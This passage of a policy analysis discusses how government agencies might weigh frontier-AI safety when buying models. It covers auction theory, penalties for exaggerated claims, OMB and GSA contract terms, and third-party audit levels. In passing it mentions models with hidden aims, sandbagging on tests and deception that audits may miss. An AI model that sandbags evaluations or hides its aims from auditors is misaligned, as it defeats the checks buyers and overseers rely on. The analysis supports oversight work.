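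How well this describes frontier AI depends on what the bidder claims. Che's bidders choose their quality in response to the competition, which fits the way a developer configures and monitors a system for one customer. In Manelli and Vincent's model, quality is fixed before bidding, which is closer to the case of dangerous capabilities, since the developer has usually trained the AI before seeing the RFP. But their argument also requires safer items to cost more to supply. Once a developer has paid for its safety research, supplying a safer AI model to one more customer may cost no more than supplying a less safe one, and then a buyer can infer little about safety from a low price. Their argument fits hidden aims poorly, because it assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell, and a developer may not know whether its AI has hidden aims.

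The evidence from real purchases is mixed and does not concern safety. Patrick Bajari, Robert McMillan and Steven Tadelis studied private building contracts in Northern California from 1995 to 2000, almost half of which the owners had awarded by negotiation. They concluded that auctions do poorly when a project is complex, the design is incomplete and few bidders are available. All three conditions seem to apply to frontier AI. However, they attribute the trouble mainly to plans that need changing after the award and to builders having no chance to contribute their expertise beforehand, not to builders lying about quality. Albano and colleagues contrast these findings with a study of German regional railways by Rafael Lalive and Armin Schmutzler, in which lines that the authorities auctioned ended up with more frequent trains than lines they negotiated directly. This may be partly because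 train frequency is very easy to verify.

### Noisy and inflated scores

A buyer can lose out even when bidders are honest, if its evaluators can't reliably tell good proposals from bad. In *Uncertain Quality Evaluation in Procurement Auctions*, Sano and Tsuruoka (2025) model two bidders whose proposals receive a score equal to their true quality plus a random error. The winner delivers exactly what it promised, so any harm to the buyer comes from the error. Bidders know that luck will partly decide the result, so they gain less by cutting their prices and compete less hard. Each bidder offers the same quality as it would without the error, but the less efficient bidder wins more often. The buyer can therefore expect lower quality and, under an additional condition on costs, a higher price.

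The errors can be large. Sano and Tsuruoka cite Hidenori Takahashi's 2018 study of bridge and building projects in Florida, in which skilled civil engineers from the state's transport department scored the same proposals independently. Disagreement between reviewers of the same bid accounted for about half the variation in scores. Officials reading plans for monitoring a frontier model are unlikely to agree more closely, since engineers have been judging bridges for much longer. It's unclear how much adding reviewers, the obvious remedy, would improve quality. Takahashi's simulations suggest that many more reviewers would lower both the price and the quality of the winning offer, whereas in Sano and Tsuruoka's model better evaluation raises quality.

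In Huang and Xia's basic model, two firms compete and a corrupt evaluator adds a fixed amount to the quality score of the less efficient one. The firms know about this, while the buyer knows that it happens but not which firm benefits. Two of their conclusions reverse the usual advice. First, in Che's model the buyer does best to give quality slightly less credit than it is worth, because this narrows the efficient firm's lead and so reduces its profit. Huang and Xia's buyer may need to give quality more credit than it is worth, so that the efficient firm can outscore the firm with the inflated score. Second, scoring no longer always beats a minimum standard, because a competition that rewards very high quality becomes an expensive way to keep the corrupt firm out.

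In that model the evaluator exaggerates, but a developer that inflates its own claims affects the scores in much the same way. The ranking does not change if all developers inflate by the same amount, but one that inflates more than the rest gains the same advantage as the corrupt firm. A minimum standard does not solve this because, as Huang and Xia note, a firm with an inflated quality score can pass a standard it does not meet.

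### When exaggeration stops paying

Punishing exaggeration would change these results if the punishment were large enough. Let *V* be the profit from winning the contract, *w₀* the bidder's chance of winning if it is honest, and *w₁* its chance if it exaggerates. The expected gain from exaggerating is then (*w₁* − *w₀*) × *V*. If *d* is the chance that somebody detects the exaggeration and makes the bidder pay, and *F* is everything the bidder then loses, the expected cost is *d* × *F*. A bidder that cares only about money has no reason to exaggerate when

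*d* × *F* ≥ (*w₁* − *w₀*) × *V*.

Suppose a contract would bring a profit of $20 million, and exaggerating would raise the bidder's chance of winning from 40% to 70%. The expected gain from exaggerating is 30% of $20 million, or $6 million. If the chance of detection is 5%, deterring the bidder takes a penalty of at least $6 million divided by 0.05, or $120 million, which is six times the profit. Making the bidder give back the whole profit would be enough only if the chance of detection were at least 30%. At a 1% chance, the penalty would have to reach $600 million, and a court might well refuse to impose that much for an exaggerated paragraph in a safety plan.

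The $120 million figure is probably too low, because it treats 5% as the chance of getting caught whether or not the bidder wins. Usually nobody investigates a losing bidder's claims. If the 5% chance applies only once the contract is running, the overall chance of getting caught is 70% of 5%, or 3.5%, and the necessary penalty rises to about $171 million. The penalty also depends on what rivals do. If the other bidders are all exaggerating, an honest bidder's chance of winning might drop to 5%, and exaggerating too might restore it to 40%. The gain is then $7 million, and the necessary penalty is $140 million under the original assumption of a 5% chance of getting caught. No bidder in such a competition is better off than if all had been honest, but any bidder that stopped exaggerating on its own would reduce its chance of winning.

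*F* includes fines, lost customers, cancelled contracts and the resignation of an embarrassed executive, so a developer with a large commercial business may have a good deal to lose from a public scandal. *d* is harder to raise. False claims are sometimes detected only after a catastrophe, as when investigators traced Carson Helicopters' falsified weight figures after a fatal crash. The condition also applies only to bidders who know that they are exaggerating. A developer that sincerely overrates its model does not expect a penalty, so a larger penalty will not make it more careful unless it starts to doubt itself.

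### The reply from repeated purchasing

The argument so far covers a single purchase, but governments buy repeatedly. A developer that disappoints an agency may want its business again, so the agency can punish poor quality without going to court.

Albano and colleagues give the fullest treatment, in a 2016 model designed with American past-performance ratings in mind. One buyer repeatedly holds the same competition between two firms. The contract can't enforce quality, but the buyer sees exactly what it got after delivery. If a firm falls short, the buyer adds a handicap to that firm's bids in later competitions. With an $8 million handicap, for instance, a $30 million bid counts as $38 million. The buyer commits to this policy at the start and can't waive the handicap later.

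A firm that cuts corners saves money now and loses profits later, so everything depends on which is larger. In the version where punishment lasts for ever, firms deliver the quality the buyer wants if the handicap is at least as large as what they would save, and if

*δ* ≥ *ψ* / (*ψ* + *β*(1 − *β*) × *m*).

Here *δ* (delta) is what a dollar of profit in the next competition is worth to the firm today. It is lower when the firm is impatient or doubts there will be one. *ψ* (psi) is the cost of delivering the quality. Each firm's other costs are low with probability *β* and high otherwise, and they change from one competition to the next. A firm profits when its own costs are low and its rival's are high, which happens with probability *β*(1 − *β*). *m* is either the gap between high and low costs or the amount by which the handicap exceeds *ψ*, whichever is smaller.

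Suppose proper safety work costs $4 million per contract, the cost gap is $12 million, and *β* is one half. A handicap of $16 million or more prevents a cheating firm from winning. The formula then gives 4 / (4 + 3), so a dollar next time must be worth at least 57 cents today. With a handicap of $8 million, a cheating firm can still win occasionally, and the minimum rises to 80 cents.

The threat costs the buyer nothing as long as it works, because no firm misbehaves and the buyer never applies the handicap. The size of the handicap depends on what the developer would save by cutting corners, not on what the buyer would lose. An agency worried about a $500 million disaster does not need a $500 million handicap if the developer would save only $4 million, provided the agency always notices the violation.

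*"Relational" Procurement Contracts* (Albano, Cesi and Iozzi 2011) uses an earlier and simpler model, in which everyone knows everyone's costs. It finds that a buyer that repeats the competition without considering past performance gets the lowest quality every time. A buyer that does consider past performance can do as well as one that negotiates a long-term relationship with a single supplier. Both must leave the supplier some profit, since a firm with nothing to lose has no reason to deliver the promised quality. *Teaching an old dog a new trick* (Albano, Cesi and Iozzi 2023) shows that a buyer can also sustain quality while treating all firms alike, by using its reserve price, the most it will pay anyone. This works if the basic project is not worth too much to the buyer and the extra quality is worth enough. An agency that cannot manage without its AI assistant would fail the first condition.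 *To discriminate or not to discriminate* (Albano, Cesi and Iozzi 2025) compares using the reserve price with considering past performance and finds that neither has clearly easier conditions to meet.

### Past performance as a safety criterion

American agencies already have something like the handicap, because a bidder with a poor past-performance rating must offer a lower price or better quality to win. EU law, by contrast, lets a buyer exclude a firm for significant or persistent failures on an earlier public contract that led to termination, damages or something comparable, but Albano and colleagues explain that the buyer can't consider past performance when it compares offers from the firms it has admitted. A European agency that thought a developer had been careless but couldn't prove it would have little recourse.

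Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so each can expect to win often and has more future profit to lose if it is shut out. But if there are two suitable developers and the agency shuts one out, the other can raise its price. With a $16 million handicap on its rival, it could charge up to $16 million more than before. Knowing this, the agency might rate the assistant's conduct "satisfactory" after all. In the model, the buyer has bound itself not to do that. Federal officials have rules about how to record past performance, but they have considerable discretion over how much it counts.

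The threat of a handicap still works when a developer replaces its models, because the company that saved the money loses the next contract, whatever it is selling by then. A developer will say that its 2026 model's failures are irrelevant because it has retired that model. That may be fair as a prediction about the new model, but the threat does not depend on prediction. An agency that wants this effect should say in its RFP that it will consider the developer's safety record across all its models, so that the company doesn't get a fresh start with each release.

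The long gap between contracts is a bigger problem. Take the benefits agency's five-year contract and a developer that discounts future profits by 8% a year. A dollar in five years is worth 68 cents to it today. If it also sees only a 70% chance that it will still be a serious competitor for this work, the figure falls to 48 cents, below the 57 cents that the formula requires. With annual contracts and the same assumptions, a dollar from the next contract would be worth 86 cents and the threat would work. Annual competitions for a national benefits system would be too much work for everyone involved, but agencies can get some of the same effect by sharing their ratings, because a developer that expects to bid to a different department next spring discounts those profits over a shorter period.

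Permanent punishment is also unrealistic. Albano and colleagues show that a temporary handicap can work if firms are patient enough. With the figures above, the handicap would have to cover the next two competitions, or about ten years for five-year contracts. The federal rules they describe generally limit debarment, a formal ban on winning contracts, to three years, so a developer could serve an entire ban between one five-year competition and the next.

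Frontier AI is least likely to meet the condition that the buyer sees the quality it received. Caseworkers will notice careless letters, but they won't find out whether the assistant could help somebody make a pathogen unless somebody tries, and perhaps not even then, since the culprit may have used the same model through an ordinary commercial account. If the buyer notices a shortfall only with probability *d* in each contract, and never blames a firm that delivered, the future profits in the formula are multiplied by *d*. With permanent exclusion and *d* at 5%, the required value of a dollar next time rises from 57 cents to about 96 cents. Even the developer on annual contracts values that dollar at only 86 cents, so the agency would have to notice about 21% of shortfalls for exclusion to deter it.

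Rare accidents also happen to careful developers, so an agency that punishes every accident will sometimes punish a careful one. Albano and colleagues expect permanent punishment to fail when the buyer observes quality this unreliably. They think temporary punishment would probably still work but leave the details to later research.

Developers will also try to influence what the agency sees. If incidents lower a company's rating, the company has a reason not to report them, as the Guam competition suggested. Asking customers about incidents, as the invented safety factor does, should help with failures that customers would eventually notice, but it helps much less when a model fails a test for dangerous capability and only the developer's staff have seen the result.

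## The case for using contract terms instead of scores

A buyer that doesn't trust bidders' promises enough to score them can put safety in the contract instead. Every bidder accepts the same obligations, the agency tests the winner's model once staff are using it, and the agency can stop using the model if it dislikes the results. US policy on buying AI has mostly followed this approach. Since December 2025, OMB has required agencies to include terms on truthfulness and bias when they buy large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind most chatbots. GSA followed in October 2026 with a standard clause that also lets the government test models for safety.

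When safety is a contract term instead of a scored criterion, bidders gain nothing in the competition by exaggerating how safe their models are, and evaluators do not have to judge a model that nobody in the agency has used. Contract terms also cover any model that replaces the one in the original proposal. A developer might replace its model five or six times during the benefits agency's five-year contract, so a safety rating from the competition would soon be out of date.

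### What OMB requires

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025) implements President Trump's July 2025 executive order. The memo covers every LLM an agency buys, except for national security systems, where OMB only encourages agencies to follow it. The order has two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that a model does not slant its answers towards a dogma, and that developers do not deliberately build partisan judgments into those answers. Both principles concern how a model behaves in use and do not cover dangerous capabilities or hidden aims.

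Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report outputs that violate the principles, and a model, system or data card (the developer's summary of how it built and tested the model). The card is the most likely of these to mention dangerous capabilities. OMB notes that cards often describe known risks and test scores, but it does not prescribe their contents, so a developer could probably comply even if its card left out its tests for biological misuse.

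An agency that needs more can ask for "enhanced" disclosures. These include the model's standing instructions, the kinds of output its safety filters block, the vendor's own bias tests and methods, and any changes a reseller has made. Some of this would help the benefits agency with ordinary safety problems. For example, a list of blocked outputs might show that the assistant refuses to discuss suicide at all, which the agency would want to know before bereaved applicants use it. But OMB wants these requests to focus on the two principles, and it tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable.

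OMB also tells agencies to identify the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract". A requirement is material if it is important enough to affect the government's decision to award or pay. A vendor that signs a contract with this label will find it harder to argue later that an omission was a technicality. OMB says the label is meant to support termination for default when a vendor refuses to correct a problem, and it could also help the government in a fraud suit under the False Claims Act. However, the label applies to the two lists of disclosures. Agencies must include separate terms on the principles, but a complete and honest card for a badly behaved model would satisfy the disclosure requirement.

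Under the OMB memo, agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. They should also amend existing LLM contracts where practicable, before using any option to extend them. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The benefits agency's contract would outlast the memo, and the terms already in the contract would still bind the developer.

### Three versions of GSA's clause

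GSA's AI clause, 552.239-7001 in its supplement to the FAR, is for the large standing contracts that GSA runs and other agencies order from. An agency that runs its own Part 15 competition doesn't get the clause automatically, but it could copy the wording.

GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. It let the government run automated tests at any time, using its own benchmarks, on the version of the system that government users had. The contractor had to supply the tools for running the tests, and the government did not have to reveal its test data or methods. The draft also barred an AI system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026) pointed out that this would restrict filters and other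 guardrails that the law does not require.

The ban on refusals came soon after a dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the department reportedly demanded the right to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", and federal agencies were then ordered to stop using the company's technology. The draft gave the government a right to test for safety but took away some of the vendor's means of providing it. Relying on standard terms therefore carries the risk that the government will write terms that make models less safe.

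GSA dropped the ban in its June draft. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, describe the bias provisions as the one area where that draft was stricter than its predecessor, because contractors now had to "ensure" compliance instead of making "commercial efforts". The draft was more lenient about the consequences of noncompliance. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that a contractor would have to pay to remove its system only if it had received written notice of the problem and failed to fix it.

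GSA announced the final version on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October, according to the law firm Covington. It is a class deviation, like the agencies' current versions of Part 15, and formal rulemaking will follow. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the main changes.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful, objective answers | "Commercial efforts" to ensure them | "Ensure" them | "Reasonable efforts" |
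| Ban on partisan or ideological judgments | Yes | Yes | Removed |
| Government's own tests | At any time, with no duty to reveal the methods | At any time, but the government must reveal its methods if it penalises a contractor for bias | Right kept, covering bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else the government chooses |
| Suspension | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | "At any time" |
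| Removal costs after termination for cause | No cap | A cap set by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |
| Notice of a change that weakens guardrails | Within seven days | Within seven days, with more flexibility for unplanned changes and emergencies | Within seven days |

### What would count as a breach

Some of the clause's duties require a result, some require effort and some require disclosure, and the government would have to prove something different for each.

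The duties that require results mostly concern data. For instance, the June draft barred contractors from training their models on government data, and the final clause lets hosting and support companies have such data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. If the developer's public chatbot reproduced an applicant's letter to the benefits agency word for word, the agency would have good evidence of a breach, and a judge could understand it.

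For the assistant's answers, the contractor "must use reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to be accurate and objective. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells a woman that she can keep claiming a benefit after moving abroad. That mistake alone is not a breach, because even a careful developer's model will sometimes be wrong. The agency would need to show that the developer had not made reasonable efforts. It might succeed if caseworkers had reported the same error forty times and the developer had done nothing. Otherwise, both sides will probably bring experts to argue about what is normal in an industry whose practices change every few months.

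It is unclear whether "reasonable efforts" also applies to the later words in the sentence, "must acknowledge uncertainty". If it doesn't, an agency could argue that every overconfident answer is a breach. A developer would reply that no LLM could meet that standard and that GSA can't have meant it. The developer seems likely to win, but GSA could settle the matter by adding a few words to the formal rule.

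Disclosure duties are easier to enforce because they come with dates. Suppose a developer updates the assistant on 1 March, learns from its own tests on 3 March that the new version gives out other people's records more readily, and tells the agency on 20 March. It has missed the seven-day deadline, and its emails will show that. The developer can still dispute whether the update was a "material change that materially increases" the risk, because GSA's wording requires both the change and the increase to be material.

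The notice requirement has two larger gaps. First, in the March and June drafts, the seven-day notice period began when the contractor identified the change, so a developer that tested less would have had less to report. Second, the requirement covers weaker guardrails, more bias and worse performance, but apparently not greater capability. If a new model can provide far more information about culturing pathogens but has the same guardrails as the old one, the developer may not have to report the change.

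Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) adds that contractors must report their own material violations to the contracting officer within 72 hours. A developer that discovers a breach nobody else could have found must choose between reporting it, which guarantees a penalty, and keeping quiet, which carries a small chance of a larger one.

The penalty may be too small to deter some developers. On a $40 million order, the 25% cap limits removal costs to $10 million. If a developer can save $4 million by skipping safety work, as in the earlier example of repeated purchasing, the threat of paying $10 million deters it only when the chance of termination is at least 40%. The full threat is larger, because a developer whose order is terminated also loses its remaining profit on the order and some of its reputation.

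### Testing and suspension after the award

Suspension avoids many of these problems of proof. Both drafts let the government suspend a model until the contractor had resolved "performance issues", a condition the contractor could dispute. The final clause drops that condition, so the benefits agency could act on carelessness it can observe but not prove.

How much a developer fears suspension depends on how the agency pays. If the agency pays for each conversation, the developer loses revenue from the first day of a suspension. If the agency has paid for a year in advance, suspension may hurt it more than the developer. An agency whose 300 caseworkers rely on the assistant to draft their letters will also hesitate to switch it off, and the developer will know this. Keeping a second model ready would make the threat of suspension more believable, but the agency would have to pay for it.

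The agency also has to notice that something is wrong. If an update raises an assistant's rate of serious failures from 1.5 to 8 per 1,000 difficult conversations, an agency that tests 200 conversations a month has a 20% chance of seeing no failures in the first month after the update. A single failure would be weak evidence of a change, because the old version would have produced at least one in about 26% of months. With 2,000 conversations a month, expected failures rise from 3 to 16, which is hard to miss. Caseworkers would need 100 hours to grade that many conversations by hand, so the clause's provision for automated assessments is important, although automated grading will be better at spotting a disclosed record than a tactless letter.

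Testing before a change is better still. The March draft required contractors to make a "reasonable effort" to give the government access to a major new version for at least 30 days before withdrawing the old one, and 15 days for a minor version. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) says the final clause also combines notice of model changes with access to the successor and tests run by the buyer. It recommends that private companies copy this structure because the structure connects "a promised right to something the buyer can actually test". A month of overlap would give the benefits agency enough time to run its 2,000 conversations on both versions and refuse to switch if the new one did worse. The overlap would be less useful if the developer retired the old version anyway.

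The power to suspend at any time also lets officials act for bad reasons. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who worries that the government could use its right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" to reject vendors over content it dislikes. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final wording leaves less room for political misuse than the drafts did, but still some. This matters for safety as well as free speech. If developers expect agencies to suspend models for political reasons, they have less reason to pay for careful safety work, because it gives them less protection against losing the business.

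### Why identical terms cannot pick out the safer offer

A contract term that binds every bidder does not help the agency choose between them. Two developers may both agree to report weakened guardrails within seven days, although one tests its model every night and the other relies on customers to complain. If the agency rates only technical quality, past performance and price, the second developer may well win, because it spends less on testing and can charge less.

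The earlier example of Che's auction shows what the buyer loses by replacing scores with contract terms. Suppose the two developers, their costs and the buyer's values are the same, but the agency writes a minimum safety level into the contract instead of scoring safety, and takes the lowest price. The efficient developer wins by charging just under its rival's cost, and it delivers only the minimum.

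| Minimum level in the contract | Price | Value to the buyer | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | $40 million | $20 million |
| 1 | $22 million | $48 million | $26 million |
| 2 | $28 million | $56 million | $28 million |
| 3 | $38 million | $64 million | $26 million |
| 4 | $52 million | $72 million | $20 million |

At level 2 the agency gains $28 million, the same as when it scored safety that it could enforce. But it would need to know its bidders' costs to know that 2 was the right level. It also gets a less safe assistant, since the scored competition produced level 4. That difference may matter a lot to people outside the agency, whose losses aren't in the table.

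But when the agency can't enforce what bidders promise, scoring gains it only $20 million, less than an enforceable minimum of 1, 2 or 3 would. The best argument for contract terms seems to be that a modest requirement is worth more than an impressive promise if the agency can enforce only the requirement. This doesn't necessarily justify GSA's clause, though, because a duty to make reasonable efforts or give notice may not secure any particular level of safety.

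Standard terms can still affect who bids. A developer that knows its model would fail the government's tests may stay away, but so may a careful developer that can't tell what the government will test for. The March draft's ban on refusals would probably have favored less cautious developers, because those with the strictest guardrails would have found it hardest to accept.

Agencies can use both contract terms and scores. In a footnote to M-26-04, OMB says they may also use the disclosures to evaluate offers if they include relevant factors in the solicitation. In its letter on the same principles, the Department of Energy goes further and tells contracting officers to include evaluation criteria on responsible AI. An agency could therefore require a system card from every bidder and give a better rating to the one whose card contains better evidence. Bidders could also offer binding commitments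 beyond the standard terms, which evaluators could then compare.

### Responsibility without control

Contractors objected mainly that GSA's drafts held the wrong companies responsible. Agencies often buy AI from resellers, or from firms that build another company's model into their own product. Palantir, which sells such a product, called it "irrational" to hold a provider responsible for everything a third party's AI does (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). It wanted GSA to withdraw the clause. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents contractors, said its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality or stop a commercial AI provider's staff from reviewing content. BSA, the software industry's trade group, argued that companies that only provide LLM services should be exempt unless they run custom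 systems for the government, because most could not comply.

Nvidia had a related complaint about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The clause would have required contractors to pass obligations on to the model's publisher, which might have no relationship with the government and never see its data. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, called those obligations unworkable and asked GSA to phase the clause in.

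GSA accepted much of this. Contractors now have to pass the clause on only to subcontractors that handle government data, and must use "best efforts" when vetting them. The clause no longer covers AI that a contractor uses only internally. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, had considered the "unbiased AI principles" technically and contractually unworkable, and responded "Hallelujah" when GSA removed most references to them. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, said several provisions could still hamper companies that want to sell to the government.

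The change suits data protection better than safety. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", which makes sense if the worry is a leaked record. But suppose the benefits agency buys its assistant from a reseller that runs a frontier model on its own servers. The developer never handles the agency's data, so the reseller may not have to pass the clause on to the developer. Only the developer knows how the model performed in tests for biological misuse, so the reseller can't disclose those results, even though it has promised its best efforts.

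### Relying on the vendor's own evidence

Even when the developer is a party to the contract, it supplies much of the evidence itself. OMB's enhanced disclosures take their bias results from evaluations "conducted by the vendor", and GSA's final clause still has contractors supply their own documentation and testing methods on request. A company that chooses its own tests can choose ones its model passes, without writing anything false. If the benefits agency receives a card reporting 98% resistance to attack, it doesn't know how hard the attackers tried.

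Defenders of this approach can fairly reply that vendors know their models best and that a written statement gives the government something to hold them to. The government's right to run its own tests also improves on paperwork alone. If the agency's tests show 80% resistance to similar attacks, the developer should have to explain the result. But the agency needs people who can design such tests. The clause doesn't provide them, though a government testing body might.

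The agency still depends on documents to assess claims about the developer's practices, and it may get them second-hand. Wiley lists subcontractor attestations among the ways a contractor can demonstrate compliance, but these are signed statements that no one outside the subcontractor has to check.

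## The case for scoring independent audits

A buyer that can't check a developer's claims can instead score the findings of an outside auditor who has. An auditor who has read the developer's internal test records, tried its models with the safety filters off and interviewed its staff knows things that the agency's evaluators won't learn from a proposal. The agency then only has to judge the auditor's thoroughness and findings.

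Supporters of scoring independent audits can accept most of what the sceptics say about exaggeration, because an audit raises the chance of detection and so reduces the penalty needed to deter a bidder. If the auditor finds the exaggeration before the award, the agency can refuse to give credit for the claim.

### What an auditor would do

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts rest on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits. Fortune (2026) reports that AVERI is a think tank and that Brundage expects accounting firms, testing firms or start-ups to do the auditing.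 Some of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that already assess models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have both experience of auditing and an interest in more of it.

Ideally, the audit would cover the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one product and wrong about the overall risk. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". For example, an auditor might find that a model protects personal data in an ordinary chat window. The benefits agency's version has different standing instructions and can search applicants' records, so the finding may not apply to it. The company might also run a more capable model internally with weaker safeguards, or store its models where thieves could reach them.

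Audits vary a great deal in depth, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Duration | Access | What the audit can and can't catch | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents and interviews | Catches glaring problems, but takes much of what the company says on trust | Feasible already |
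| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some view of the model's internals; samples of logs; decision and incident records; interviews across the company | Catches negligence and cherry-picked test results, but assumes the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, training data, any decision or process, continuous monitoring | Catches most concealment, but could miss very sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
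| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of computing, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Catches determined deception, except by wholly new methods | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor might repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that it followed its release rules. They would also look for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. An AAL-2 audit is therefore more useful than a buyer's own tests for checking claims about hidden aims, though it would not settle them.

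A high level does not mean that the developer is safe. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so any agency that uses the scale has to look at the conclusion as well as the level.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, which might be defined as those that produced a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. Its very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. A $1 million audit would add 2.5% to the cost of a $40 million contract, and less if the developer used the same audit in other competitions.

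AAL-1 is feasible today, and the paper cites METR's review of an Anthropic risk report as one of the first examples. If the forecast was right, a developer willing to open its records should now be able to get an AAL-2 audit, but an agency can't assume that every bidder could. The two highest levels are not yet realistic requirements for a federal purchase.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require an audit before buying AI for high-stakes uses such as health and defence. The government would specify the audit's level, the risks it covers and the auditor's accreditation. They see this as a middle course between requiring audits of the whole industry and doing nothing, though it would not reach developers that don't sell to governments. This proposal makes an audit a condition of purchase. Elsewhere they expect audits to help developers stand out in competitive procurement,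 which is a better argument for scoring audits than for requiring them, but they don't explain how evaluators would score one.

### What the government can test itself

The Commerce Department has a centre at NIST for testing frontier models. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now CAISSI. Its web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons.

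A contracting officer can read CAISSI's published assessments, but recent ones cover Chinese open-weight models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which bidders are unlikely to offer a federal agency. Testing bidders' models on request isn't among the centre's listed tasks, but working with other departments on evaluations is, so an agency could ask. The agency may also be able to use CAISSI's methods. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", which is how much more people can do with a model than without it. Once that guidance is final, an RFP could tell bidders to follow it in their misuse reports.

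The centre's work with GSA is closer to ordinary purchasing. It supports USAi, a platform where, GSA says, agencies can try AI models at no cost to them. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes an agreement under which the two bodies will produce guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and tools for measuring them afterwards. MeriTalk adds that the centre will choose and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing. Bordoloi's *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using USAi in June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 16 by the end of the year.

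A contracting officer at one of those agencies could probably get and use test results from USAi if the RFP announced the test and every bidder's model was on the platform. The benefits agency could run its difficult conversations there. But the joint work focuses on performance, security and functionality in everyday government tasks, so it will provide little evidence of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

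In July 2026, NIST also launched a separate platform, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that their developers have never seen. The scores are public, but AITE opened with three tests and results from one model (NIST, 2026). The tests concern quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, so the scores would not help a buyer choose a benefits assistant. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns that the scores may not carry over to other tasks and are not endorsements.

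AITE could become more useful because agencies may be able to supply tests as well as read results. An organisation that provides a private dataset and a task gets measurements of leading models on that task. The benefits agency might offer its 2,000 conversations, with the applicants' details removed, and require bidders to submit their models. For now, NIST is accepting very few new tests and takes models first come, first served, so the results might arrive too late for the agency's award.

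Outside firms can also help build tests. The data company Scale AI worked with CAISSI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. Accuracy was generally about 50%, and the best model reached roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous.

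A contracting officer can't use these overall figures to compare bidders. The officer would need scores for the exact versions on offer, and would have to get them through Scale or CAISSI because the questions are secret. The evaluators would also have to decide whether 67% was a good score, since a model that answers more chemistry questions correctly is more useful to a chemist and possibly to someone who wants to poison people.

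The Commerce Department may eventually offer a more direct service through its National AI Center, a separate office in San Francisco that opened to help American AI companies export. *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the department's chief technology officer said the center could be an "evaluative front end" for agencies and wants GSA as a partner. The service is still a plan, so contracting officers have no results to use.

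### Three designs applied to three bidders

Suppose the benefits agency has three bidders for its national contract, all invented and all rated "good" on technical quality and past performance.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $42 million | $38 million | $34 million |
| Audit | AAL-2, seven months | AAL-1, four weeks | None |
| Auditor's conclusion | Safeguards against misuse hold; the company followed its release rules in 9 of 12 sampled cases | No serious problems found | None |
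| Serious failures, if the agency tests 2,000 conversations | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| What the agency doesn't know | Nothing important | It breaks its release rules about half the time | Its safeguards against biological misuse are weak |

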